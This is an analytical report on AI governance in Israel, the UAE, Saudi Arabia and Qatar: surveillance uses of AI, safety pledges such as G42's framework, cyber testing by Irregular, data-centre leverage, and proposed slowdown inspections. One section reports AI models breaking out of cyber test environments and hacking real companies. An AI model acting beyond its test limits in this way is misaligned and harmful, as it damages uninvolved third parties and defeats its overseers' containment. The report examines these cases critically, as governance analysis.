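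The clearest accusation against a company concerns ToTok, a messaging app popular in the UAE. In December 2019, the New York Times reported that American officials believed Emirati intelligence used the app to track users' conversations and movements. The newspaper also traced links between ToTok and G42. Apple and Google removed the app from their stores. ToTok's founders denied that it was a spying tool, and the UAE's telecoms regulator said Emirati law forbids unlawful interception.

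Israel's military has used AI in war and on a much larger scale. The Israeli news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported in April 2024 that a system called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers often approved strikes on them after a very brief check. The army replied that Lavender was a database for comparing intelligence, not a list of confirmed targets, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute from documents because the army keeps its targeting records secret.

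American companies supplied some of the computing. The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI models in March 2024 was nearly 200 times its level just before the Hamas attack of October 2023. Such a large multiple can result from a very low starting point, and it does not show what the military used the models for. OpenAI said it had no partnership with the Israeli military.

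### When can a supplier restrain a state?

In August 2025 The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's main electronic intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud in the Netherlands. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. An earlier company review had found no evidence that the army had used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza. Microsoft began a new review after the report, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting and had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

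Smith stressed that Microsoft had relied on its own business records and had not read the customer's data. A provider that respects its customers' privacy can see how much they store and which services they use, but not whether the files contain phone calls or payroll records. Microsoft therefore depended on journalists who had sources inside the unit, and a state that kept its secrets better would probably not have been caught.

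The decision also came too late to stop the project. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article. The store was said to hold 11,500 terabytes, which takes about eleven days to copy over a 100-gigabit connection, so a customer with a few weeks' warning can move all its data. An Israeli official said that losing the services did not damage the army's operations. Microsoft kept its other contracts with the ministry, including those for cybersecurity. The unit faced a real but limited sanction, in that it lost a convenient supplier and had to explain itself in public.

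A customer can protect itself in advance through its contract, as Israel's government did with Project Nimbus. Google and Amazon provide it with cloud services from data centres in Israel under this 2021 contract, worth about $1.2 billion. Officials said at the time that the terms barred the companies from cutting off service because of a boycott. In October 2025 the same three outlets reported, citing leaked documents, that the contract also bars Google and Amazon from suspending the government's access even if it breaks their usual terms of use. They also reported that the companies would use a secret signal to tell Israel if a foreign court had forced them to hand over its data.

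Google and Amazon denied evading legal obligations, and Israel's finance ministry said the suggestion that it makes companies break the law was baseless. Google has long said that Nimbus is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military work. Employees who did not believe this protested in Google's offices in April 2024, and the company fired about 50 people. If the reported terms are accurate, Google could discover a breach as serious as the one Microsoft found and have no contractual right to respond as Microsoft did.

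A supplier's terms can restrain a state only if the state still needs the supplier, the contract lets the supplier refuse service, and the supplier is willing to lose the business. Microsoft gave up a small part of its Israeli revenue. OpenAI would risk much more by cutting off a security agency in Abu Dhabi, where it is negotiating for a data centre and where MGX, one of its regular investors, is based. An order from the American government would be a stronger restraint than any company's terms, but Washington has its own security ties with Israel and the Gulf states and would issue such an order for its own purposes.

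People who use open models can avoid the supplier's terms almost completely. In March 2025 The Guardian and its partners reported that Unit 8200 was training its own language model on intercepted Arabic conversations. The Israeli army declined to discuss the model and said it used various methods to prevent terrorism. Anyone with enough recordings and a few servers can now do something similar by adapting a published model. K2-Horizon's licence does not restrict what people use the model for. TII's licence for Falcon forbids some uses, but TII cannot switch off a copy running on someone else's computer.

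## Which AI safety rules and tests do these states and their firms take part in?

None of the four states is known to legally require developers to test models for dangerous abilities before release. Israel, Saudi Arabia and the UAE have signed non-binding international declarations on the risks of frontier AI. Two Abu Dhabi organisations, G42 and the Falcon developer TII, promised in 2024 to publish safety rules for their own models. G42 did so in February 2025, but TII had not by December 2025. Irregular, a private company with Israeli founders, does much of the testing linked to the region, and the models it examines are American.

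### What the law requires

Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens (2025), in *AI Governance in the GCC States*, studied the national AI strategies of the six Gulf monarchies and related policies up to January 2025. They call the common approach "soft regulation" because the governments publish strategies and ethical principles but mostly avoid binding rules. They warn of "ethicswashing", in which a state announces ethical principles that nobody enforces. Israel made a similar choice in December 2023, when its innovation and justice ministries left AI to each industry's existing regulators instead of proposing a general law.

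The binding rules that exist mostly protect personal data or bank customers. For example, a Saudi hospital can be fined for misusing patients' records in an AI system, but a Saudi developer would not break the same law if its model helped someone design a biological weapon. The table gives the main rules and promises.

| State or firm | Rule or promise | Date | Duty | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
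| Israel | Amended privacy law | In force Aug 2025 | Protect personal data, including in AI systems | Fines by the privacy regulator |
| Israel | Council of Europe AI convention | Signed Sept 2024 | After ratification, assess and reduce AI's risks to human rights | Reports to the other parties |
| Saudi Arabia | Personal data law | Enforced since Sept 2024 | Handle personal data lawfully | Fines of up to SR5 million |
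| Qatar | Central bank's AI guideline | Sept 2024 | Get approval for high-risk AI in finance | Central bank supervision |
| UAE | AI rules of Dubai's financial free zone | Sept 2023 | Tell people when AI handles their data | Fines, inside the zone only |
| Israel, Saudi Arabia, UAE | Bletchley Declaration | Nov 2023 | Cooperate on frontier AI risks | None |
| Israel, Qatar, UAE | Pax Silica | Dec 2025 (Israel); Jan 2026 (Qatar, UAE) | Cooperate on AI supply chains | None |
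| G42 | Seoul commitments; own framework | May 2024; Feb 2025 | Test its models and hold them back if safeguards fail | G42's own managers |
| TII | Seoul commitments | May 2024 | Publish and follow a safety framework | None |

One defence of this gap is that the region has no model for a frontier law to regulate. California's 2025 law, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union presumes a "systemic risk" above 10²⁵. By the earlier estimate, the main training of K2-Horizon, the UAE's strongest model, took about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations, a fortieth of the Californian threshold and a quarter of the European one. If Abu Dhabi copied either law now, it would probably cover no local model.

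That defence does not cover the foreign models that run in the region. When ADNOC uses OpenAI's agents to plan an oil field, the binding safety duties come from outside the region. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of how they assessed catastrophic risks. An Emirati regulator can read those summaries but cannot demand further tests, such as tests in Arabic or on an oil company's equipment. A host state could make such tests a condition of running a model on its territory, but none of the four is known to have tried.

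### Declarations, a treaty and the UN

Israel, Saudi Arabia and the UAE were among the 28 countries that, along with the European Union, signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI safety summit, in Britain in November 2023. Qatar did not sign. The signatories agreed that frontier models could cause serious, even catastrophic harm and that their developers have a particular duty to test them. Mid-East.Info says G42 took part in the declaration, but only governments signed it.

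The same three states joined a ministerial statement at the Seoul summit in May 2024, in which governments promised to work towards shared thresholds for severe risks. None of the four signed the separate Seoul Declaration, which came from a smaller leaders' meeting. Of the four, only the UAE signed the statement at the Paris summit in February 2025. Not signing it is weak evidence of indifference to safety, because the United States and Britain also refused and the text dealt more with access to AI, jobs and energy than with dangerous models.

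Israel is the only one of the four to have signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, the first international treaty on AI. It signed in September 2024, on the day the treaty opened for signature, but had not ratified it by the end of 2025, so the treaty's duties did not yet bind Israel. Albous and colleagues record all six Gulf monarchies as non-participants, but they could not have signed at first, because outside Europe only states that had helped draft the text were eligible. Even after Israeli ratification, the convention would not clearly cover the army's targeting systems or Unit 8200's language model, because it does not apply to national defence and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

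The international network of AI safety institutes, made up of government bodies that examine advanced models, is closer to practical testing. In its first joint test, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, partly to learn how much small differences in method change the result. The network's ten founding members in November 2024 were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. None of the four states was a founder, and none appears to have joined since. Kenya's membership suggests that a country can take part without great wealth or a leading model, so the UAE's absence looks more like a choice.

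The region is better represented at the United Nations, but the three bodies covered here do advisory work and do not test models. All four states accepted the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which passed without a vote in March 2024 and calls for safe and trustworthy systems. The 39 members of the UN's advisory body on AI, which finished its work that year, served as individuals. They included the Emirati AI minister, Omar Al Olama; a Saudi legislator, Latifa Al-Abdulkarim; and an Israeli health executive, Ran Balicer, but no Qatari. The three Gulf states also take part in the 2021 recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific organisation, which Israel left at the end of 2018.

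### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is an American-led agreement on the AI supply chain, from minerals and chips to data centres and models. The first signing was on 12 December 2025, according to a photograph in the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed*. Israel was a founding member, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). Qatar signed on 12 January 2026, going by the dates in The Week's *Pax Silica* (2026). The UAE, which had attended the first summit, became the ninth signatory two days after Qatar, in Abu Dhabi (Middle East Online's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica initiative* gives the day as a Wednesday).

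Saudi Arabia stayed outside Pax Silica. Gulf News' *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica alliance to secure AI, chip supply chains* reports that Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of the alliance, held first talks with Riyadh in January and pointed out that the United States and Saudi Arabia already had a large AI deal. Bahrain joined Qatar and the UAE in signing a joint statement on AI opportunities at the June 2026 Pax Silica summit, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*.

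In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, members agree to reduce excessive dependence on any one supplier and to give trusted partners access to the whole range of AI technology. They want to cooperate more closely on investment security practices and incentives, and to protect private investors against dumping and overcapacity. This protection is evidently aimed at China, although the text names no country. Members also agree to work together to keep sensitive technology and critical infrastructure out of the wrong hands, and to build trusted networks, cables and data centres.

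Pax Silica's members "encourage", "seek" and "intend", but nothing is required of them and no body checks whether they follow through. Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions* concludes that the declaration does not appear to bind its signatories as a treaty would. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean reports criticism that the group is non-binding and unfocused, but still thinks it well placed for its purpose. The group had grown to 24 countries by June, plus the European Union and Taiwan.

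The declaration says little about model safety. It calls trustworthy systems essential to security and prosperity and lists frontier models as part of the supply chain, but it contains no requirement to test models, no threshold for dangerous abilities and no procedure for reporting accidents.

A second text, the San Francisco Declaration, came a little closer. Ten members, including Israel, Qatar and the UAE, signed it on 15 November 2026, and Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) prints it in full. Its definition of the "sensitive technologies" that members want to protect includes software and knowledge whose theft would give a hostile actor a military or intelligence advantage, which is broad enough to cover model weights. It also mentions technologies whose misuse could endanger the members' security. But the only shared commitment is to safeguard these technologies, and a government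 could meet it by guarding a model well without ever finding out what the model can do.

The signatories also decided to set up working groups. One of the five proposed topics is the security and resilience of "super intelligence", the text's term for AI, and that group could take up testing if its members wanted to. Another is "pro-innovation" policy, which suggests that new duties for developers are not the main aim.

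### What G42 and TII signed in Seoul

G42 and TII are among the sixteen organisations that agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), dated 21 May 2024. AGORA, a database of AI rules, lists all sixteen in its entry of the same title (2024), including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta.

According to the law firm Freshfields, each company promised to publish a safety framework that defines the level of risk it considers intolerable and explains how it intends to stay below it. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not stay below that level. The details were due before the Paris summit of February 2025. The commitments are voluntary, and a company that misses the deadline faces no penalty beyond bad publicity.

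METR, an American research group that tests AI models, keeps a list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The December 2025 version includes TII among the signatories that had not published a framework, ten months after the deadline. France's Mistral and China's Zhipu had not published one either.

When TII signed the safety pledge, its chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, called the institute a "firm believer" in trusted and secure AI and promised to keep its models open, according to The National's *UAE developers join Google and Microsoft in global AI safety pledge* (2024). TII could argue that small models like its recent Falcons are far from any dangerous threshold, which is probably true today. Publishing a short document with that argument and the test results would have fulfilled the pledge.

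The missing framework matters more because Falcon's weights are open. TII cannot control copies of the model once people download them, so deciding whether to release the weights is almost its only safeguard. The framework would explain how TII makes that decision.

Four more companies have joined the original sixteen on the Seoul list, but none of the twenty is Saudi, Qatari or Israeli, so Humain and AI21 Labs are both absent. Also missing is MBZUAI, the university behind K2-Horizon, the region's best model. MBZUAI may well test its models, but it has not made the public promise that G42 and TII made.

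### G42's framework

G42 published its framework on 5 February 2025, just before the Paris summit. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares it with eleven others on nine elements, such as thresholds, protection of model weights and conditions for stopping development. Six of the policies contain all nine elements: those of G42, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. METR helped G42 write its framework, so it is not a neutral judge, but its comparison consists mostly of quotations that anyone can check.

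G42's framework covers two dangers. One is a model that could help a person with only introductory biology develop a biological weapon, or help design a much more damaging new one. The other is a model that could automate powerful cyberattacks and cause critical damage. Anthropic and OpenAI also watch for models that could take over AI research. G42 mentions autonomous operation and advanced manipulation only as possible later additions.

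G42 first compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of other models. Suppose the new model scores 50 on a biology benchmark, and another company's model, already proved to be below the danger threshold, scores 60. G42 then presumes that its own model is also below the threshold and need not test it further. Otherwise, G42 examines the model in depth. Its testers use special prompts, further training and software tools to bring out abilities that the model might not otherwise show, and they may test an Arabic or Hindi model in its own language.

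The shortcut saves a small developer a lot of work and is probably safe for most of G42's models, but it is least reliable for specialised ones. A model trained on laboratory data could do badly on a general biology test and still be good at the one task that matters. According to the framework, there has been less research on how to evaluate such biological design tools.

When a model reaches a threshold, G42 must apply stronger safeguards. Deployment safeguards limit what users can get out of the model, and security safeguards protect its weights. Each kind has four levels. If G42 cannot reach the required deployment level, it must restrict the model's release. If it cannot reach the required security level, it must stop developing the model's abilities further. These rules are clear, more so than some larger companies' policies.

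Security level 3 requires model weights to withstand concerted, state-supported attempts at theft. The requirement at level 4, the maximum, is almost word for word the same, so an outside auditor would have trouble deciding which of the two levels G42 had reached.

G42's framework leaves decisions to the company's own managers. It creates a Frontier AI Governance Board made up of the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. The board reviews the most capable models, investigates breaches and reports serious ones to the company's executive committee, which also approves changes to the framework. The framework requires an external review every year but gives the reviewers no power to stop a release.

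G42 has published one follow-up to the framework, its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* of 7 October 2025. It had promised a transparency report with "key safety insights and risk assessments" when it announced the framework. The report has chapters on risk assessment before development and deployment, red teaming (attacks by the company's own testers) and incident reporting. It also describes a "Frontier AI Governance & Sensitive Use Case Committee", which appears to be the board with a new name and a wider task. In February 2026, around the time the first annual review was due, G42's *Publications* list did not include a report by an external reviewer.

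The framework covers only models that G42 develops. OpenAI's and Microsoft's models in G42's data centres come under those companies' own policies. G42 is shifting from developing models to renting out data centres, so the framework applies to a shrinking part of its business. G42's separate promises about chips and buildings cover access to them and don't address what a model can do.

### Irregular

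Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded Irregular in 2023 as Pattern Labs. The company took its present name in September 2025, when it announced $80 million in funding from investors led by the American firms Sequoia and Redpoint. Lahav also co-wrote the RAND study that defined the five security levels for model weights.

Irregular builds simulated computer networks and lets an AI model act in them as an attacker or a defender. Testers can see which tasks the model completes alone and where it gets stuck. OpenAI's April 2025 safety report on its o3 and o4-mini models describes three kinds of task that Irregular set them: avoiding detection, moving through a simulated network, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic has also used Irregular's evaluations.

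Such results help a developer decide whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold like the one in G42's framework. They are more credible than the developer's own tests because the people who design the tasks do not depend on the model's success. The testing is not fully independent, however, since the developer chooses and pays the tester and decides how much of the work to publish. The Israeli government has no known role in this testing. If Israel set up a testing institute, its AI directorate could hire from the same pool of specialists.

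### Tests that reached real companies

Cyber tests can do harm if the model gets out of the simulation. In August 2026, CNN reported that this had happened with a Meta model, after similar cases at other developers (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). In September, The Indian Express reported a case involving Google's Gemini (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*).

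Blame is hard to divide after an accident of this kind. The developer knows the most about the model and decides to test it, but whoever builds the test environment is responsible for keeping it isolated from outside systems. If these are two companies, their contract determines who pays, and such contracts are seldom public. The company that was harmed has not agreed to any of this and may not know at first that the attack came from a test.

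G42's framework would be of limited help in such a case. Its deployment levels protect against users who misuse a finished model, and its security levels protect against thieves who want the weights. Neither scale covers well a model that acts outside the limits of its test before release. That danger fits best under "autonomous operation", which G42 has put off addressing. Adding it to the framework now would be a small change and easy to justify.

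Existing laws also fit the case badly. Under SB 53, a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight counts as a catastrophic risk only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A break-in at three companies would normally fall far below that threshold. Israel and the UAE both punish unauthorised access to computers, but prosecutors would have to show that someone intended it or was at fault, which is difficult when nobody told the model to leave the test environment. No rule or promise in the table requires a tester in Tel Aviv or Abu Dhabi to prove beforehand that this environment is sealed.

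## Does hosting data centres give a state power over AI governance?

The UAE has won better access to American chips, but there is no public case of a Gulf state or Israel using a data centre to change how a developer tests or releases its models. The sites are still small compared with what the largest developers run, and the hosts depend on Washington more than American developers depend on them. An agreement to limit the training of frontier models could give the hosts more power, because one large site outside the agreement might be enough to undermine it.

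### Five steps from a building to a rule

Wasil's claim in the Atlantic Council essay, that hosts will have disproportionate influence, seems to need five steps:

1. The host controls the land, power and law at the site.
2. Developers need its capacity.
3. They cannot move elsewhere cheaply.
4. The host is willing to use their dependence.
5. A developer or a foreign government therefore changes a rule or practice outside the host's territory.

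Host states have the usual control over sites on their territory. The Emirati government could cut the power or change the law, and Israel stopped issuing grid permits for 140 days. But American companies are due to run the largest Abu Dhabi cluster, using chips that the US government can withhold.

It is less clear whether developers need the capacity, since OpenAI has still not signed its lease. But opposition to data centres in the United States may make foreign sites more valuable. *Technology Injunctions*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, counts 41 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states in November 2026, and voters chose restrictions in all but one.

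President Trump took the opposite position on 20 November, when he said that American companies would not be allowed to build data centres abroad and would face a "tremendous tax" if they did. He added that he had not yet told his staff, so there was probably no detailed plan. MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) describes the threat as a new risk to a $153 billion regional pipeline. *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (Essaid, 2026) suggests that the uncertainty could give Gulf technology companies an edge. That may be right commercially, but a Gulf company that fills its data centres with local customers gains no leverage over OpenAI. Ten days after the threat, two of the four operators in Nvidia's Israeli plan were American-owned, so the threat evidently did not stop them.

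The hosts' willingness to use their influence over AI governance depends on what they want. INSS reports that when the United States did not respond to the 2019 attack on Saudi oil facilities, Gulf rulers concluded that their oil no longer guaranteed American protection. They hope that the world will come to depend on their data centres as it once did on their oil, and that Washington will then defend them. A government with that aim would use its influence to get air defences and chips long before it asked for safety tests.

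Wasil can also be read as making a weaker claim, that hosts will at least be included in the talks. But membership of the existing groups does not match computing power. Israel helped found Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain agreement, although it had only about 10,000 GPUs for AI users almost a year later. Saudi Arabia, with much larger building plans, did not join.

### What could a host demand?

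Suppose a developer has 5 GW in all. A host that shuts it out of a 200 MW site removes 4 percent of its capacity, and one that shuts it out of 1 GW removes 20 percent. To put a price on this, assume that:

- each gigawatt earns the developer $500 million a month after rent;
- the rent is $600 million a month per gigawatt, roughly what an owner needs to recover a $35 billion site in five years;
- the developer can free a tenth of its remaining capacity at little cost by postponing experiments.

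developer's loss = (capacity lost − spare capacity) × months to replace it × $500 million per GW

| Site lost | Spare capacity | Months to replace | Developer's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 MW | None | 12 | $1.2bn |
| 200 MW | 480 MW | 12 | None |
| 1 GW | None | 12 | $6bn |
| 1 GW | 400 MW | 12 | $3.6bn |
| 1 GW | 400 MW | 3 | $0.9bn |
| 1 GW | 400 MW | 24 | $7.2bn |

Suppose the host wants the developer to delay a new model worldwide by three months for extra testing. If the developer loses a fifth of its $2.5 billion monthly earnings during the delay, the total cost is $1.5 billion. A host with 1 GW could secure the delay if replacing the site took a year, but not if it took three months. A host with 200 MW could not secure it even if the developer had no spare capacity. It could still ask for something cheaper, such as testing a model in Arabic before local use. That might cost a few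 million dollars, and most developers would probably agree to it to avoid a dispute.

Carrying out the threat is also expensive. The owner of an empty 1 GW site loses $7.2 billion a year in rent, which is more than the developer loses in most of these cases. A rich state can afford that once, but every other tenant would notice.

Contracts can help either side. If the host owes $2 billion for closing the site, the developer's loss in the fourth row falls from $3.6 billion to $1.6 billion, and in the fifth row the developer comes out ahead. If the host instead keeps the site open but imposes a costly rule, a tenant that leaves may owe the remaining rent. Two years' rent on 1 GW is $14.4 billion, which would deter most tenants from leaving. A careful developer would insist on a right to leave if the host changes the law.

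A host's bargaining power also depends on who paid for the site. The economist Raymond Vernon argued in 1971 that a host country gains bargaining power once a foreign company has built a mine, because the company cannot move it. In Abu Dhabi, the Emirati side is building the data halls before OpenAI has committed, so the host has more to lose if negotiations fail. The UAE's best chance to ask for safety terms is in the lease, but it also badly needs the tenant to sign.

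### What could the supplier withhold?

The United States can put pressure on a host in several ways, some much faster than others. The fastest is to restrict access to a model. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), on 12 June the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everybody. A second letter on 26 June exempted some trusted partners, and international access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July, 19 days after the first order.

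Cutting off software updates would take longer to have an effect. GPUs keep running without new drivers and security fixes, but they become easier to attack and may not support the latest models. Cutting off repairs would take even longer to matter. If 5 percent of the roughly 430,000 GPUs in a 1 GW site failed each year and nobody replaced them, 86 percent would still work after three years.

A refusal to sell new chips hurts the host mainly because others keep building. According to Epoch AI, the largest AI site doubles in power every ten months. If that continued for three years, the leading site would be about twelve times as large as today's, while the host's site would have shrunk by a seventh.

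*A chip deadline and a war* (EnterpriseAM, 2026) points out that AMD and Qualcomm chips need the same approvals as Nvidia's. Buying them would therefore protect the Gulf only against trouble at Nvidia itself. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) calls the Gulf's bet on Nvidia huge.

In the worst case in the table, the developer loses a fifth of its capacity for two years and can rebuild elsewhere. The host could lose access to its best models within days, and to leading chips for as long as Washington chose. But each cutoff would also hurt the supplier by giving customers another reason to look for substitutes. After the June order, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

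### Why a hard-to-replace point matters more than size

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call this kind of power "weaponized interdependence". Their 2019 theory, as Woodward and Rogoyski summarise it, starts from the fact that global networks run through a few hubs. A state that controls a hub can cut others off (the chokepoint effect) or watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect). Whether users have another way round the hub matters more than its size.

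One of their main cases is SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. In 2018 SWIFT suspended several Iranian banks under threat of American sanctions that European governments opposed. Hosting the company's headquarters did not give Belgium the final say, because SWIFT's member banks needed access to the American financial system.

SWIFT also provides some evidence for Wasil's view. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury was able to demand payment records from SWIFT's data centre in Virginia because it was on American soil. Hosting the data centre gave the United States real power to monitor the traffic, but SWIFT later limited that power by keeping its European messages elsewhere.

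Frontier AI depends on some hubs that are hard to replace, but the Gulf's data centres are not among them, because a 1 GW site in Abu Dhabi does the same work as one in Texas. ASML's factories use far less electricity than such a site, yet no maker of the most advanced chips can manage without their machines. Even that position has limits, since the Dutch government has restricted ASML's sales to China under American pressure. Israel's network engineers are harder to replace than a data centre, but their employer is run from California.

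A host might find the panopticon effect more useful. Jesse Marks, a consultant, told EnterpriseAM that whoever controls a data centre can in theory see what runs inside it. At Stargate UAE, encryption and American operators would hide most of the content, but the host could still measure electricity use and could often tell from it when a large training run started and stopped. That information would be useful to an investor or a rival, and essential to an arms-control inspector.

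### Rules these states have changed

The clearest success is the July 2026 rule, in which Washington rewrote its export regulations in the UAE's favour. Hosting data centres was only one cause, alongside the Emiratis' part in the Iran war and their investments in America. Israel also regained free access to chips when the Trump administration dropped the diffusion rule. Israel's influence on that decision is hard to isolate because the rule would have limited many other countries too, and American companies also objected to it.

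Washington has changed Gulf practice in return. G42 gave up its Huawei equipment. In 2025, according to INSS, the UAE and Saudi Arabia had to keep their Blackwell systems physically separate from anything that used Huawei technology. All of this concerns who may have chips and on what security terms, and doesn't affect how developers check whether a model is dangerous.

When these states did change a technology company's behaviour, they wanted more control for themselves. The UAE got BlackBerry to comply with its rules in 2010 by threatening to suspend the service. Israel reportedly obtained a cloud contract that removed a safeguard by preventing Google and Amazon from cutting it off for breaking their terms of use. Both cases show that a customer can win concessions without hosting a large share of anyone's computing power.

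At least one senior Emirati official wants more safety testing. Faisal Al Bannai, an adviser to the UAE's president, said in October 2026 that a company that builds a model should not be the only one to certify it. Khaleej Times' *UAE official calls for independent AI safety checks amid rapid advances* (2026) reports that he called for independent reviews and common benchmarks, with stricter checks where a model affects hospitals or traffic. The UAE could require such reviews in the lease for Stargate UAE or in ADNOC's contract with OpenAI, but it has not announced any plan to do so. It would be easier to start with TII, which is overseen by a council that Al Bannai runs and had still not published its own promised safety framework at the end of 2025.

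### If governments agreed to slow frontier AI

Some leading developers say they want to slow down. Sam Altman suggested in October 2026 that the main companies might be close to announcing a pact, according to Khaleej Times' *AI race only speeding up, not slowing down, say industry executives* (2026). Dario Amodei wants companies to slow down only as far as they can without losing their lead over China. Al Bannai said "nobody is going to slow down". A pact between American companies would apply to their servers in Abu Dhabi as well as in Texas, and the host state would have no say in it.

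A pact between governments is further away. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November that the two sides were setting up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

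Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also reports the Chinese state agency's version, in which Xi called more generally for AI to stay under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included the agreement, and that Trump opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI. None of this limits AI training. The meeting also poses a problem for Wasil's claim, because the two governments that matter most have begun to talk without any of the Middle Eastern states that host data centres.

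Suppose they went further and banned any training run of more than 10²⁷ operations, ten times the Californian threshold. At the 40 percent efficiency assumed earlier, the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi could complete a run of that size in about five months, and the full 1 GW in about a month. The 35,000 GB300s that Washington approved for G42 would need roughly a year. If the agreement left out the UAE, a developer could do banned runs there while complying at home. China would have to consider that possibility and might continue its own large runs as a precaution.

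To prevent this, large Gulf and Israeli sites would have to declare much the same things as American and Chinese ones:

| Declaration | Possible check | What the check could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Location, owner and IT load | Satellite images and electricity meters | Underground halls; many small sites |
| Number and type of chips | Delivery records and random rack counts | Smuggled chips |
| Start, end and size of large training runs | Chip records compared with power use | One run disguised as several |
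| Links to other data centres | Network contracts and traffic volumes | Weights carried out on a drive |
| Main customers | Contracts and ownership records | Front companies |

The list would also need to include sites whose operators claim to run only inference. Developers improve a finished model by having it produce huge numbers of answers and training it on the better ones. Producing those answers is inference, and developers can split the work across many sites.

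Declaring the locations of data centres would be sensitive after the Iran war. *UAE minister* (Stan, 2026) reports that the software company Salesforce lost both of its Emirati data centres on the first day of the war, and that the UAE's AI minister says the country will stop advertising where its data centres are. States could declare locations only to inspectors, as they do under nuclear safeguards. But Iran is a member of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and an AI agency with a similar membership would have to keep the declarations secret from some of its own members.

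No inspector today would be acceptable to both the United States and China. The American export-control officer in the UAE can check chips under American law, but Beijing would be very unlikely to accept the officer's findings. Chinese inspectors in a data centre running American models would alarm OpenAI. A neutral agency could use sealed meters and chip records to measure the size of a training run without seeing the model, if American and Chinese engineers had tested the equipment first. G42's promised tracking system might supply some of the data.

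The nuclear record suggests that the UAE might agree to inspections. In a 2009 agreement with Washington, it gave up uranium enrichment and fuel reprocessing to get American nuclear technology. Israel has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and keeps international inspectors out of its Dimona nuclear site, so it would probably demand an exemption for military computers. Such an exemption would do little harm at first, because the 10,000 or so GPUs now used for AI in Israel would need almost four years for a training run of 10²⁷ operations. The 200,000 that companies plan to install there by 2030 could finish the same run in a couple of months if the operators linked them.

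A slowdown agreement would therefore give hosts more power than they have now. A state with about 1 percent of the world's AI capacity could spoil the agreement, and it could ask for chips or military protection in return for joining. The United States could reduce what it had to offer by applying the agreement to American companies wherever they operate and by refusing new chips to any state that stayed out. The host would then keep its power only over chips its own companies already had.

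### Talks, conditions and the choices of middle powers

Wasil's proposal for talks between the United States, the UAE and Israel requires the least commitment from the countries involved. India could join through I2U2, an existing group of these three countries and India. Part of this has happened without Israel, since a US-UAE working group on AI first met in April 2026, according to The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026). Such talks are easy to start and can produce a shared standard, but the standard would not be binding.

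Washington could instead make security a condition of supply. It could require break-in tests, encrypted weights, identity checks on large customers and regular outside audits. The two governments could also tell each other the dates, size and expected abilities of planned training runs. An American inspector with power to demand documents could oversee the arrangement. These conditions would achieve more than talks, and Washington could introduce them with each new Saudi licence and when G42's exemption expires.

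Sharing training plans needs more caution because Sheikh Tahnoon oversees Emirati security and also chairs MGX, which owns shares in three competing American developers. A developer could reasonably refuse to let him see its timetable. The plans would have to go through officials with no part in the investments, and the UAE has not shown that it keeps security and investment roles separate.

Chatham House, the British research institute, looks at the same relationship from the host's side and describes four choices for middle powers: specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, share resources with similar states, or hedge between suppliers. It treats the UAE as an example of alignment from a position of strength, because Abu Dhabi used its money and energy to get access to American technology. It advises such states to put the terms in writing, including when the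 superpower may suspend them, and to keep enough expertise at home to judge what they are buying.

A written guarantee would have helped little in June, when allies lost access too. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the problem to satellite navigation. America was an ally and had stopped degrading its civilian GPS signal, but Europe still built its own system, Galileo, because it could not fully trust any promise to keep the service running. They recommend that states negotiate guarantees and also use open models they can run themselves. The UAE already does some of this with K2-Horizon.

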